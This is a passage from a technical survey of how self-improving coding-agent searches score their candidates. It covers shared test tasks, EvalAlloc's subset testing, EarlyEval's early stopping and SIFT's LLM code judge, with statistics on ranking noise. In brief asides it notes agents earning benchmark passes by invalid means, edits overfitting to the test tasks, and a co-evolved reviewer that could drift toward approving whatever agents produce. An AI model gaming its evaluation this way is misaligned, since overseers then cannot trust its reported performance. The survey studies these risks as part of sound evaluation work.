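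Some of DarwinX's gains are too large to be due to chance. On a benchmark of web-browsing tasks, the search used 300 artificial tasks and the final test used 1,260 real ones. The share solved rose from 43.5% to 93.0%, not counting passes that an audit removed because the agent had got them by invalid means.

### Whether an archive makes up for the noise

An archive may make wrong scores less harmful because it lets a search return to agents that scored badly. Zhang and colleagues tested this with a version of the Darwin Gödel Machine that always picked the top scorer as the next parent. It reached 39.7% on SWE-bench and 30.0% on Polyglot, compared with 50.0% and 38.0% for the usual version. Repeats of the usual search on Polyglot varied little, so the lower score there is probably not just chance. But the version that always picked the top scorer also explored fewer kinds of change, so we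 can't tell from this experiment how much of the difference came from noise.

GEPA also keeps a pool of candidates, but its gains disappeared in the tests by Zeng and colleagues. Those tests are a poor test of an archive because GEPA does not keep weak children. Each search was also limited to 128 task runs on Terminal-Bench, enough for about seven passes over the 18 validation tasks.

An archive does not protect the final choice in the same way. It gives the search more candidates to choose from, which inflates the highest score a little more. On 60 independent tasks, going from 40 equally good candidates to 80 raises the inflation from 14 points to nearly 16.

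Dai and colleagues argue that a diverse archive eventually helps because the search can combine its members. They tested four versions of the TerminalWorld agent that had scored well during the search. These solved 24, 25, 26 and 27 of the held-out tasks, and a version that merged their changes solved 28. A one-task gain over the best of the four is well within the noise. Faults in the test system had also lowered some of the four scores at first, and these rose by five to ten tasks when the researchers reran the failed attempts. On the web-browsing benchmark, DarwinX tried several merges and rejected all of them, so the gain there came from a single line of descent.

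## Shared tasks during search and extra tests for the finalists

A search can compare candidates more reliably, without extra task runs, by giving them the same tasks. Otherwise, one candidate may score higher only because its tasks were easier. When two candidates share tasks, only the tasks on which their results differ contribute to the gap between their scores.

Luo and colleagues give the variance of the difference between two scores. Let $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ be the variances of the candidates' results on a single task, and let $\sigma_{AB}$ be the covariance, which is positive if the two tend to pass and fail the same tasks. When both run the same $k$ randomly chosen tasks, the variance of the difference is

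$$\frac{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2-2\sigma_{AB}}{k}$$

With separate random tasks, the covariance term drops out and the variance is larger. Sharing tasks is the same idea as common random numbers, a method long used in simulation.

Suppose one agent solves 40% of tasks, another solves 50%, and they get the same result on 80%. Then only the better agent solves 15% of the tasks, and only the weaker agent solves 5%. The variances of their per-task results are 0.24 and 0.25. Both agents solve 35% of the tasks, compared with 20% if their results were unrelated, so the covariance is 0.15. With shared tasks, the per-task variance of the difference is therefore $0.24 + 0.25 - 2(0.15) = 0.19$. On 60 shared tasks, the standard error of the difference is $\sqrt{0.19/60}$, or 5.6 points. On 60 separate tasks each, it is $\sqrt{0.49/60}$, or 9.0 points. The search would rank the weaker agent first about 4%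 of the time with shared tasks and 13% with separate ones. Each agent would need 155 separate tasks to match the precision of 60 shared ones.

Sharing tasks does not reduce run-to-run variation. The agent in the previous section's example passes half of its tasks 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time. If it runs the same tasks twice, its results will differ on 18% of them on average. The difference between its scores on two runs of the same 60 tasks would therefore have a standard error of 5.5 points, almost as much as for the two agents above. If agents are this erratic, nearly all the noise that remains after sharing tasks is run-to-run variation, and only more runs can reduce it.

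### Random draws and fixed sets

The Huxley-Gödel Machine, by Wang and colleagues, gives each agent its own random tasks. Fu and colleagues object that an agent can get easy tasks by luck, and add that a single task run is an extremely noisy signal. Agents share few tasks at first. Two agents that have each run 15 of the 60 SWE-bench tasks have fewer than four in common on average. If one agent solves 40% of tasks and another solves 50%, the weaker one ranks first about 29% of the time when each runs 15 separate tasks, and about 19% of the time when both run the same 15.

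Two features of the Huxley-Gödel Machine reduce this problem. Agents that do well get more runs, and on a pool of 60 tasks the strongest eventually run most of them, so their scores become comparable. The search also chooses parents by clade rates, which average out some of the luck of drawing easy tasks. The objection applies most to choosing which young agents to keep testing.

The Mendel Gödel Machine follows the same rules, except that it makes the agents' task draws overlap more. It keeps a pool of all tasks that any agent has failed and gives them a higher weight when drawing an agent's next task. Liu and colleagues want the overlap because agents from different branches can learn from each other only on tasks that both have run. More overlap also makes scores easier to compare, but the pooled tasks are harder than average, so an agent that gets most of its tasks from the pool will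 look weaker than an equally good one that got ordinary random draws.

In SIFT, Fu and colleagues' own search, each new agent first runs four tasks to screen out broken agents. Those that pass all run the same 50 Polyglot tasks. With a Qwen model running the tasks, the best score on those 50 rose from 16% to 38%. On all 225 tasks, the starting agent scored 20.0% and the selected one 31.1%, a gain of 11 points instead of 22. If the selected agent solved the same 19 of the 50 search tasks again, it gained only 8 points on the other 175.

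Part of this shrinkage is the winner's curse. Another part may be overfitting, where the search makes changes that help only on the tasks it keeps using. The edits respond to failures on those tasks, so they tend to target whatever makes those tasks hard. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026) also warns that repeated optimisation against a fixed set of tasks may encourage adaptation to the benchmark. SIFT's figures are not enough to separate the two causes, because both raise the score on the 50 tasks and neither raises it elsewhere.

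A search could periodically replace its shared set of tasks. The edits would then respond to a wider range of failures, but scores from the old and new sets would not be directly comparable, so the search would need some way to put them on the same scale.

### Replaying finished searches with fewer tests

Luo and colleagues built such a scale. They wanted to know how a search should divide its task runs between guiding the search and choosing the final scaffold. They tested this on four benchmarks:

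- HotpotQA has questions whose answers combine facts from several documents.
- HoVer asks whether a claim is true, which also requires several pieces of evidence.
- DROP has questions about a passage that require steps such as counting or arithmetic.
- IFBench tests whether a model follows precise instructions.

For each benchmark, the researchers used 300 tasks to guide the search and choose the winner, and about 300 others only to score the winner. They used two search systems, ShinkaEvolve and AdaEvolve, in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and keeps good versions. Each search produced 80 scaffolds from the same starting program, and the researchers ran each combination three times. DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote the scaffolds, and Qwen3.5-9B, a much smaller model, ran the tasks.

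They first ran 24 searches in which every scaffold was tested on all 300 tasks. They then replayed these searches using only some of the recorded results, to see how well a shorter test would have ranked the same scaffolds. In each replay, the first ten scaffolds kept their full results and the rest were scored on 60 tasks.

Close-pair agreement is the share of scaffold pairs that the short test puts in the same order as the full test, counting only pairs whose full scores differ by at most three points. Archive regret is how much worse the ten scaffolds ranked highest by the short test are than the ten ranked highest by the full test. In the table, "informative" tasks are those that some scaffolds solve and others fail. The response model is a statistical model that estimates a full score from a short test.

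| Tasks for each scaffold | Score used | Close-pair agreement | Archive regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same informative tasks | Response model | 73.2% | 0.43 points |
| Same informative tasks | Share solved | 69.8% | 1.02 points |
| Different informative tasks | Response model | 67.4% | 0.56 points |
| Same random tasks | Response model | 64.9% | 0.71 points |
| Different random tasks | Response model | 62.6% | 0.78 points |

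Guessing would get half of the close pairs right. Accuracy is 12.6 percentage points higher than that when scaffolds run different random tasks, and 23.2 points higher when they share informative tasks. Sharing alone accounts for little of the improvement, adding 2.3 points when the tasks are random. It adds 5.8 points when they are informative, but that figure is probably too high because each scaffold in the unshared version ran 60 of the 120 most informative tasks, so some of its tasks were less informative than those in the shared set.

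The second row shows why the search needs to score scaffolds on a common scale. Ranking scaffolds by their share of tasks solved gave almost the same overall rank correlation as the response model (0.865 compared with 0.862), but more than twice the archive regret. The first ten scaffolds had run all 300 tasks, while later ones had run only informative tasks, which are usually harder, so a later scaffold could be better than an early one and still have a lower score. The Darwin Gödel Machine's archive has the same problem because it mixes short and long tests.

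Losses from poor task choice are small in absolute terms. Even with different random tasks, the ten scaffolds that seemed best were on average less than one point worse than the true top ten. The best short test still got more than a quarter of the close pairs wrong.

The replays also leave out error from run-to-run variation. The short test and the full test use the same recorded results, so a lucky pass counts in both, and the replays measure only the error from choosing tasks. This omission matters less here than it would for coding agents, because Luo and colleagues set the temperature to 0, which leaves little such variation.

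### How EvalAlloc spends its task runs

Luo and colleagues used these findings to design EvalAlloc, a three-stage procedure that replaces only the testing part of a search.

**Full tests for the first ten candidates.** The first ten working scaffolds run all 300 tasks, and EvalAlloc uses the results to find informative tasks. If $p$ is the chance that a scaffold solves a task, the variance of the result is $p(1-p)$, which is highest when $p$ is 50%. Ten results give only a rough idea of $p$, so EvalAlloc treats $p$ as uncertain, subtracts two standard deviations from the estimated variance, and multiplies the result by four. A task gets a score of 0.73 if five of the ten scaffolds solved it, 0.25 if eight did, and −0.16 if all ten did.

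The same results train the response model, which comes from the theory behind educational tests. It estimates the chance that scaffold $c$ solves task $i$ as

$$q_{ci}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}},\qquad x=\mu+\eta_i+b_c+u_i\cdot v_c$$

Here $\mu$ is a constant, $\eta_i$ is how easy the task is, and $b_c$ is the scaffold's general ability. The last term multiplies two short lists of numbers, one for the task and one for the scaffold, so the model can represent scaffolds that are good at different kinds of task.

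Each later candidate runs 60 tasks. The 54 most informative tasks are the same for everyone. EvalAlloc picks the six most informative of the remaining tasks and updates this selection after every candidate. The numbers that describe the tasks stay fixed, so the model estimates only the new scaffold's ability, then predicts its results on the 240 tasks it did not run. For example, if the scaffold solved 30 of its 60 tasks and the model predicts that it would solve 180 of the others, its estimated score is 210 out of 300, or 70%. Using the 50% it solved in the short test as its score would have been far too low.

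These two stages take 3,000 and 4,200 task runs if all 80 scaffolds work. Together, that is 30% of the 24,000 runs needed for full tests.

EvalAlloc then uses successive halving to choose one candidate from the whole pool. It puts the 300 tasks in a random order, tests the candidates on the first 30, and keeps the best 30 candidates. It keeps 15 after 60 tasks, eight after 120, and one after all 300. Candidates do not repeat tasks they ran during the search. A candidate that was tested on 60 tasks during the search will already have run about a fifth of the tasks in each round, so it needs about 24 new runs in the first round. The four rounds add at most about 4,270 runs, which brings the total to 48% of full testing.

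A candidate's results now come from a mixture of informative and random tasks, so the share it has solved is again misleading. From the second round on, EvalAlloc corrects this share by adding a fraction of the difference between the model's prediction for all 300 tasks and its prediction for the tasks the candidate has run. Suppose a candidate has solved 50% of the tasks it has run, and the model predicts 55% on those it has run and 65% on all 300. With a fraction of 0.8, its corrected score is 50% + 0.8 × (65% − 55%) = 58%. EvalAlloc chooses the fraction from the data and makes it smaller when the predictions match the results poorly.

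EvalAlloc splits the candidates into two halves and corrects the scores in each half with a model trained on the other half and the first ten candidates, to avoid correcting a candidate's score with a model trained on its own results. The final candidates have run every task, so the last round needs no correction and EvalAlloc picks the winner from real results alone. The model can still influence which candidates reach that round.

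### Scores, costs and ablations

Luo and colleagues compared EvalAlloc with five other ways of testing. The scores below are averages over the four benchmarks on tasks the search never used. The task-run figures are percentages of the runs needed to test every scaffold on all 300 tasks.

| Method | ShinkaEvolve score | Cost | AdaEvolve score | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tests; return the last working scaffold | 50.4% | 0% | 59.1% | 0% |
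| Halving at the end only | 67.8% | 22.0% | 64.0% | 23.1% |
| Random half of the tasks for each scaffold | 69.1% | 42.4% | 68.9% | 49.3% |
| Cascade: 60 tasks, then all 300 for the most promising | 69.5% | 46.6% | 70.1% | 56.0% |
| All 300 tasks for each scaffold | 69.7% | 84.4% | 70.9% | 99.2% |
| EvalAlloc | 70.8% | 43.8% | 72.3% | 46.4% |

Full testing cost less than 100% with ShinkaEvolve because scaffolds that fail to run cost nothing, and ShinkaEvolve does not replace them. AdaEvolve asks for another scaffold when one fails to run.

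The second row shows that ShinkaEvolve produced good scaffolds even without scores to guide it, and that halving at the end found them. This raised the score from 50.4% to 67.8%, which is 90% of the gain from full testing. With AdaEvolve, halving alone achieved only 41% of the gain from full testing, so scores during the search mattered much more. Returning the last working scaffold without testing it is risky. On HotpotQA with ShinkaEvolve, these scaffolds averaged 46% with a standard deviation of 40 points, so at least one of the three searches ended with a scaffold that could barely answer anything.

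The cascade, which resembles the Darwin Gödel Machine's gates, fully tests only the scaffolds that reach the top quarter on their first 60 tasks. This should take 40% of the task runs needed to test every scaffold fully. With AdaEvolve, it took 56%, which means that about 45% of the scaffolds got the full test. This could happen because a search improves over time, so new scaffolds reach the top quarter of earlier ones more than a quarter of the time.

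EvalAlloc scored higher than full testing in all eight combinations of benchmark and search system, by 0.1 to 2.8 points and by 1.2 points on average. The standard error of that average lead, estimated from the variation between repeats, is also about 1.2 points, so the average alone does not show that EvalAlloc is better. But if the methods were equally good, EvalAlloc would lead in all eight combinations only once in 256 times. It is probably at least as good as full testing on these benchmarks, with about half as many task runs. Its lead over the cascade is less consistent, since the cascade scored slightly higher on HoVer with both search systems.

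In three ablations with ShinkaEvolve, Luo and colleagues removed one part of EvalAlloc at a time. Replacing the informative tasks with random ones lowered the average score by 2.9 points, the largest drop. Removing the halving at the end lowered the score by 1.7 points and reduced the cost from 43.8% to 27.4%. Removing the response model lowered the score by 1.2 points on average but raised it on DROP and IFBench.

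The second of these results is the most reliable. The version without halving scored lower than the full method on all four benchmarks, and the comparison was paired because both chose from the same scaffolds. The other two ablations needed new searches, which produced different scaffolds. Their standard errors are about 1.5 points, so the effect of the response model could easily be due to chance.

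Larger search budgets did not consistently improve results. On DROP, Luo and colleagues tried search budgets of 20%, 30% and 40% of full testing. The 30% budget had the highest average score, and the 20% budget was comparable. After the search, halving among only the 30 best candidates gave most of the improvement that halving among all candidates gave.

### Whether this would work for coding agents

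All the evidence for EvalAlloc comes from question answering, claim checking and instruction following. In the main experiments, one model with nine billion parameters ran all the tasks. Further experiments used another small model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on DROP, and a different model to write scaffolds on IFBench. EvalAlloc remained competitive with full testing, but the ranking of the methods changed, so the best way to test may depend on the models.

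Coding agents would probably gain less from the shared tasks, because run-to-run variation accounts for more of the difference between two agents' scores. This variation also makes the ten full tests less useful. If five of ten candidates solved a task, the candidates may differ on it, or every candidate may solve it half of the time. The informativeness formula gives both kinds of task the same value, but only the first kind helps to compare candidates.

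The full tests at the start also take up a larger share of a small search. Running ten candidates on the Darwin Gödel Machine's 200 tasks would take 2,000 task runs, more than half of the 3,690 estimated for its whole search. A team could run fewer full tests by training the response model on results from earlier searches, if tasks that were hard for the old agents are also hard for the new ones.

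Halving the number of task runs does not always halve the number of tokens used. With ShinkaEvolve, EvalAlloc made 52% as many runs as full testing but used 65% as many tokens. EvalAlloc concentrates its runs on better scaffolds, which tend to use more tokens per task, and on the 60 tasks with the most variable results, which used 8% to 13% more tokens than average. With AdaEvolve, it made 47% as many runs and used 45% as many tokens, but one full-testing search had used an unusually large number of tokens, which made the comparison more favourable to EvalAlloc.

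### Estimating a score from part of a benchmark

Two other studies from 2026 tested how well part of a benchmark can stand in for the whole. Asgari, Olsthoorn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating More with Less*, used published results from ten agent benchmarks, with 12 to 101 agents each. They chose 10%, 20% or 50% of the tasks in various ways and compared each agent's score on those tasks with its score on the full benchmark.

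Choosing tasks at random worked well. On SWE-bench Verified, the typical error was 5.0 points with 50 tasks, 3.3 with 100 and 1.6 with 250, close to what sampling theory predicts. The number of tasks matters more than the percentage, so 20% of a small benchmark gives a poor estimate. On Terminal-Bench, where 20% is 18 tasks, the error was 7.7 points, and on a set of 50 airline customer-service tasks it was 10.8.

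The best alternative on average was to sort the tasks into categories and take one from each in turn. The categories depend on features such as the software project, the length of the description and whether it includes an error trace. With 20% of the tasks, this method reduced the error on SWE-bench Verified from 3.3 to 1.8 points. For one agent, GPT 5.2 Codex, it reduced the cost of the test from $225 to $47 with an error of 0.8 points. But with 50% of the tasks, the method's error was 2.8 points, worse than random choice. This is probably because 30 of the 89 categories contain only one task, so taking one from each in turn uses up the small categories early and gives them too much weight in the score.

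Choosing tasks that about half of the other agents had solved gave poor estimates of the full score. On SWE-bench Verified, the error with 20% of the tasks was 12.6 points, almost four times that of random choice. The same kind of tasks worked best for Luo and colleagues, but they used them to compare scaffolds and estimated the full score with a response model. Tasks of medium difficulty are good for telling agents apart, but the share an agent solves is a poor guide to its performance on the rest of the benchmark.

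Choosing hard tasks also gave bad estimates, but it found more failures. Asgari and colleagues had a language model rate the difficulty of every task from its description. On SWE-bench Verified, the 100 tasks it rated hardest produced a median of 53 failures per agent, compared with 27 for random tasks. The hard tasks cost $80 to run, compared with $45 for the random ones. A self-improving search could use hard tasks for diagnosis, since its edits start from failures, but it would need other tasks for scoring.

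She and Lin (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking in Production*, studied one agent as it changed over time, which is closer to what happens in a search. The agent answers questions about data and has tens of thousands of monthly users. Its benchmark has 519 questions and takes about three hours to run. They took 574 past runs from 52 days, used the first half to choose questions and train models, and tested the methods on the second half.

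They used a fixed set of questions covering the whole range of difficulty. They ranked the questions by how often earlier versions had failed them, divided the ranking into equal bands and took the middle question from each. A response model then helped to estimate the full score. The table compares this method with choosing questions at random. Its last two columns show the share of all pairs of runs that each method put in the right order. These shares were calculated from the reported rank correlations.

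| Questions run | Error, random | Error, fixed set | Pairs in order, random | Pairs in order, fixed set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 (10%) | 4.4 points | 3.3 points | 83% | 85% |
| 100 (19%) | 2.9 points | 2.7 points | 88% | 89% |
| 250 (48%) | 1.5 points | 1.2 points | 93% | 94% |

The most accurate method chose each question based on the agent's answers so far. With 200 questions, its error was 1.0 point, compared with 1.8 for random choice. The production team still adopted the fixed sets because the system can run their questions in parallel and developers can compare two versions question by question.

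Another method also shows that estimating scores and ranking agents are different problems. It skips questions whose results have been stable over the past week and fills in the usual result. When it ran about half of the questions, its scores were off by 3.2 points, more than twice the error from choosing questions at random. But it ordered about 95% of pairs correctly, slightly more than random choice or the fixed set. Versions tested on the same day get the same filled-in results, which shift their scores without changing their order.

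The fixed sets also worked, without changes, on 299 runs of five other agent families. With 200 questions, the error was 1.5 points, compared with 1.4 for the original agent and 1.9 for randomly chosen questions. A set chosen from one day of earlier results (14 runs) was almost as good as one chosen from four weeks of results. A self-improving search might therefore be able to reuse difficulty rankings from an earlier search, though these agents all worked on the same benchmark. She and Lin recommend choosing the questions again after large changes to the agent and periodically running the full benchmark to check the estimates.

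### Whether a partial test can rank near-equal candidates

Errors of one to three points are small enough that a subset can still be used to reject weak candidates, but near-equal candidates are harder to rank. Neither study of subsets reports how often its subsets rank such pairs correctly, and She and Lin note that they did not test decisions at a pass mark. The paired formula can be used to estimate this, with an adjustment because the subset is part of the full test. The table assumes that two candidates get the same result on 80% of a benchmark's 500 tasks and that both run the same random subset. It shows how often the subset would reverse the order that the full test gives.

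| Difference on the full test | 50 tasks | 100 tasks | 250 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 37% | 31% | 16% |
| 5 points | 20% | 10% | 0.6% |
| 10 points | 4% | 0.5% | below 0.1% |

For candidates two points apart, 100 tasks give the right order 69% of the time. Luo and colleagues measured 65% on pairs up to three points apart, using shared random tasks that also made up a fifth of the benchmark. Choosing informative tasks instead raised this to 73%. A high overall rank correlation can hide these mistakes because most pairs in a large group are far apart and easy to order.

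The full test can also rank near-equal candidates in the wrong order. If two candidates are as erratic as the agent that passes its tasks either 90% or 10% of the time, and their true scores differ by two points, one run of each of the 500 tasks would rank the worse candidate first about 15% of the time. Three runs of each task would reduce this to about 3%. At June 2026 prices, three passes over SWE-bench Verified cost $2,100 to $2,800 per candidate. Testing the eight candidates that reach EvalAlloc's last round this way would cost $17,000 to $22,000, as much as the Darwin Gödel Machine's whole search. Testing only the best two would cost $4,300 to $5,600.

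## Cheap signals used in place of task runs

The methods described so far choose which tasks to run and complete every run they start. A search can also replace task runs with a signal of a candidate's quality that takes less compute to obtain. The smallest change is to start every run but stop it once the result looks certain. Other methods judge a candidate from its code, or only from the text of the edit that produced it, and run tasks for the most promising candidates. One search goes furthest and never tests a candidate on a task.

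### Stopping a run before it ends

An agent often keeps working long after the result is settled. Shi and colleagues describe a 45-step run in which the agent had to fix a function that returned file paths with backslashes instead of forward slashes. It reproduced the bug by step 20, fixed it with a one-line change at step 23, and spent the remaining 22 steps testing the fix without changing the source code again. Failures can be just as predictable, for example when an agent keeps repeating an edit and gets the same error each time.

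EarlyEval trains two classifiers that estimate probabilities from measurable features. After each step of a run, one estimates the chance that the run will pass, and the other estimates the chance that it will fail. If either estimate reaches a threshold, EarlyEval stops the run and records the predicted result. Because the two estimates are separate, a run that looks unlikely to pass can continue if its estimated chance of failing is still below the threshold.

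EarlyEval trains its classifiers on finished runs by other agents on the same benchmark. It cuts each run off after every step and labels each partial run with the final result, so a 45-step run supplies 46 examples, including an empty one from before the first step. Examples from longer runs get less weight, so that every run counts equally. Of the 517 features, 115 describe behaviour, such as the number of edits per test or the number of steps since the last error. Another 320 summarise the text of the task, the agent's commands and the replies. The remaining 82 use the reference solution, if the benchmark has one, and mostly measure how far the agent's work overlaps with it. Each classifier is a large set of small decision trees that takes less than a millisecond per step. A language model would need a call at every step, which would use up part of the saving.

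Shi and colleagues tested EarlyEval on 7,805 SWE-bench Verified runs by 16 agents. They predicted each agent's results with classifiers trained only on the other 15. At a threshold of 95%, EarlyEval stopped 35% of the runs and predicted 95% of those correctly. It saved 26% of the steps, 33% of the input tokens and 29% of the output tokens. Input tokens fell most because late steps resend the longest history. Agents' scores changed by 1.1 points on average.

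The full and shortened tests ranked the 16 agents almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.991. Thirteen agents kept the same place, and the correlation is consistent with one agent moving two places past two others. A threshold of 75% would have saved 63% of the steps, but the average score would have been off by 4.1 points.

### Whether the classifiers would work on self-edited agents

The figure of 0.991 is weak evidence about a self-improving search, because all 16 agents used the same scaffold with different models, while a search keeps the model fixed and changes the scaffold.

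A second experiment, with 37 combinations of scaffold and model on Terminal-Bench, comes closer. Shi and colleagues removed from the training data either all runs with the tested agent's model or all runs with its scaffold. At a threshold of 85%, EarlyEval saved 35.4% of the steps on agents with an unfamiliar model and 17.7% on agents with an unfamiliar scaffold. Pass predictions were correct 82% of the time with an unfamiliar model and 69% with an unfamiliar scaffold, while fail predictions were correct 88% and 92% of the time. Shi and colleagues therefore ranked the agents with the failure classifier alone. With unfamiliar scaffolds, this saved 12.7% of the steps and gave a rank correlation of 0.994. But the models in those agents ranged from GPT-5-mini to Claude Opus 4.5, so many of the agents were much further apart than a parent and its child.

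Dropping 11 of the 60 tasks would save about as many steps as the 17.7% saved by early stopping, without a classifier and without recording any wrong results. But it would raise the standard error from 6.5 to 7.1 points for an agent that solves half of its tasks. Early stopping also saves more input tokens, 29% in this case.

Self-edited agents might be easier to predict than unfamiliar scaffolds, because a child shares most of its code with a parent that the search has already run. A search could train the classifiers on its own early candidates. However, an edit may change the behaviours that the classifiers rely on. When Shi and colleagues removed the behavioural features, the saving on SWE-bench Verified fell from 26.0% to 16.4%, a larger drop than from removing any other feature group.

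EarlyEval is least reliable for edits that rescue failing runs, because it has no information about what an agent would have done next. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, produced an edit that made the agent start over if its finished work had changed nothing or only test files. Earlier agents would nearly always have failed from that state, so the failure classifier could stop the run just before the second attempt and record a fail. The search would then miss the benefit of the edit. None of the agents in the EarlyEval experiments came from a search, so it is unknown how often this would happen. A search could estimate the rate by letting a random tenth of the runs that the classifier would stop continue to the end.

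Stopping a run early also shortens its log. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the model that proposes the next change reads the agent's faulty solution and the tests it failed, and a stopped run may have neither. Shi and colleagues recommend EarlyEval for comparing versions during development and full runs for published scores.

### Judging a candidate by its code

SIFT, the search by Fu and colleagues, uses a language model to judge candidates that have not yet finished their tests. The judge receives the main program and all the Python tool and utility files of two agents, except files that are identical in both. It is instructed to write down its reasons before ranking the agents by how likely they are to perform well, so that the reasons shape the ranking. It sees no benchmark tasks or results. SIFT compares each new candidate with up to ten of the strongest agents in the archive and records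 each comparison as a win for one agent. Ten comparisons cost about 7% as much as the 50-task test.

The comparisons are incomplete and may contradict each other, so SIFT combines them with the Bradley-Terry model, a method from 1952 for ranking competitors by the results of paired contests. It gives each agent $i$ a positive strength $\theta_i$ and assumes that the chance of $i$ beating $j$ is

$$P(i\succ j)=\frac{\theta_i}{\theta_i+\theta_j}$$

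If one agent has twice the strength of another, it should win two comparisons out of three. Let $W_{ij}$ be the number of times that $i$ has beaten $j$. SIFT chooses the strengths that maximise

$$\sum_{i\ne j}(W_{ij}+\lambda)\,\log\frac{\theta_i}{\theta_i+\theta_j}$$

The constant $\lambda$ adds a small number of imaginary wins in each direction between every pair of agents. Without it, an agent that won all its comparisons would have infinite strength.

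Suppose A has beaten B once, B has beaten C once, and the judge has never compared A with C. If $\lambda$ is 1, the strengths are about 1.30, 0.97 and 0.73. The model therefore gives A a 64% chance of beating C, although the only evidence is their results against B.

### How SIFT uses the rankings

SIFT ranks the agents by strength and again by their score on the 50 tasks, with the best agent at rank 0 in each case. It then draws parents with probability

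$$P(i)\propto e^{-\alpha r_b(i)-\beta r_a(i)-\eta\log(1+v_i)}$$

where $r_b$ is the rank by strength, $r_a$ is the rank by score, and $v_i$ is the number of times the search has already chosen the agent as a parent. Fu and colleagues set $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\eta$ to 1, so the weight is $e^{-(r_b+r_a)}$ divided by $1+v_i$. An agent that is first in both rankings has a weight of 1 before its first use. An unused agent that is second by strength and third by score has a weight of 0.05. The search would have to use the leading agent 19 times before the two weights were equal.

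This rule favours the leaders far more than the Darwin Gödel Machine's does. If both rankings agreed and the search had not yet used any agent, the top two would get 98% of the draws. The term for previous use is therefore important. With $\eta$ set to zero, an o3-mini search reached 30.1% on Polyglot, compared with 35.1% under the usual rule, though each figure comes from one search.

A new candidate that passes the four-task screening joins a queue for the 50-task test, and the search can use it as a parent while it waits. SIFT orders the queue by the sum of the two ranks, using the parent's score for any candidate that doesn't have its own yet. In one search, the judge gave the highest strength to an agent that scored lower than several others. The search edited that agent, and its child scored 42%, the highest in the run. Averaged over five runs, most of SIFT's speedup came from writing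 and testing candidates in parallel, and a smaller part came from editing candidates before their tests had finished.

### Polyglot scores with and without a judge

The table shows the selected agents' scores on all 225 Polyglot tasks.

| Judge | Tasks run by o3-mini | Tasks run by Qwen3-Coder-30B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent, no search | 14.2% | 20.0% |
| None | 29.8% | not reported |
| gpt-5-mini | 31.6% | not reported |
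| Qwen3-Coder-480B | not reported | 31.1% |
| gpt-5.4 | 35.1% | 32.0% |

With o3-mini, the strongest judge added 5.3 points, or 12 tasks. Without a judge, SIFT did about as well as the Darwin Gödel Machine, which scored 30.7%. All four o3-mini searches with the gpt-5.4 judge beat the only search without one, but that search would have had a one in five chance of scoring lowest even if the judge made no difference. The gpt-5-mini judge added only four tasks, which could easily be luck.

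Fu and colleagues also ran two searches on 60 SWE-bench Verified tasks, one with a judge and one without, using 800 task runs for each search. They took the two agents the judge rated highest in the first search and the two highest scorers from the second, and tested each agent three more times. In these retests, the agents chosen by the judge averaged 51.4% and the high scorers averaged 46.7%. Most of the gap came from one high scorer, which solved 51.7% of tasks during the search but only 42.2% in the retests.

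The judge also ranked its top two agents in the wrong order. They recovered from badly formatted patches in different ways, and the judge ranked one lower because, in its assessment, that agent's method could put an edit in the wrong place without warning. The lower-ranked agent scored 53.3% on the new tests, and the other scored 49.4%. Fu and colleagues report that the judge generally favours cautious changes over additional machinery.

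That preference sometimes helps. In an o3-mini search, one agent gained a tool for running a project's tests and a prompt line telling it to use the tool. It solved 44% of the 50 tasks. A child of that agent added a much larger component that analysed the tests in advance, and also solved 44%. The judge's comparisons gave the parent a strength of 2.37 and the child 1.90. On the full set of 225 tasks, the parent did slightly better, solving 35.6% against the child's 33.8%.

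### What the judge needs to see

Fu and colleagues tested different ways of showing the code to the judge. One version gave it the starting agent's code followed by every edit that led to each candidate, so the judge had to work out the final program itself. The other gave it each candidate's complete files. Across 50 agents, the rank correlation between the resulting strengths and the measured Polyglot scores was 0.40 with the edits and 0.68 with the full files. If the strengths and scores roughly follow a normal distribution, the judge put about 64% of pairs in the right order with edits and about 75% with full files.

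Showing each pair twice, once in each order, roughly doubled the judging cost and made almost no difference to the correlations, which were 0.43 with edits and 0.67 with full files. SIFT therefore shows each pair once.

A cheaper judge can correlate with the full benchmark almost as well overall as a more expensive one and still rank the best agents poorly. Fu and colleagues repeated their Terminal-Bench search with gpt-5 in place of gpt-5.4. The rank correlations with the full benchmark were 0.71 and 0.72, each over 20 candidates. Among its own top five agents, gpt-5 agreed with the benchmark on the order of only half of the ten pairs, no better than guessing, while gpt-5.4 agreed on all ten. The agent gpt-5 ranked first was not the best its search had produced.

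Each judge was tested on only ten pairs from one search, which is little evidence. One pass over the benchmark's 89 tasks has a standard error of about five points, so its scores could rank close agents in the wrong order, and gpt-5.4's perfect result was probably partly luck. Fu and colleagues suggest using a cheap judge for most comparisons and a stronger one for the leading agents.

The judge's main weakness is that the source files don't show how the model that runs the tasks will use the code. A new tool may be free of faults, but o3-mini may ignore it or call it at the wrong moment. The Bradley-Terry model also gives each agent a single strength, which hides trade-offs such as an edit that might help with long debugging sessions but hurt simple syntax repairs. In Fu and colleagues' best runs, the judge was a stronger model than the one running the tasks, so the results don't show how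 well an agent's own model could judge its candidates.

In the Red Queen Gödel Machine (Fu et al., 2026), a reviewer agent supplies an additional signal on each Polyglot task before the full Polyglot evaluation, and the search improves the reviewer along with the coding agent. Changing the reviewer might correct mistakes that a fixed judge would repeat throughout the search. But scores from earlier and later versions of the reviewer would not measure the same thing. The reviewer could also drift towards approving whatever the current agents produce unless the search regularly checks it against real results.

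### Predicting the score from the edit

Darzi and colleagues replace the judge with a formula. At each step, a model proposes eight edits, spread across the four best agents so far. The formula scores each edit, and the search builds and tests only the highest-scoring one.

The formula is linear:

$$\hat v = w\cdot X + b$$

$X$ contains nine numbers. One is the share of tasks the parent solved. The other eight come from the text of the edit, which an embedding model converts into 1,536 numbers, giving similar texts similar lists. A random projection then reduces these to eight. The search tests 96 trial edits before it begins, half on the starting agent and half on 24 of its children. Least squares fits the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ to the measured scores, and the search never updates them.

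The formula's predictions are weak. Darzi and colleagues tested them on trial edits held out from the fit, and the rank correlation was between 0.18 and 0.34 in the four combinations of model and benchmark. By the same conversion as for the SIFT judge, the formula puts 56% to 62% of pairs in the right order.

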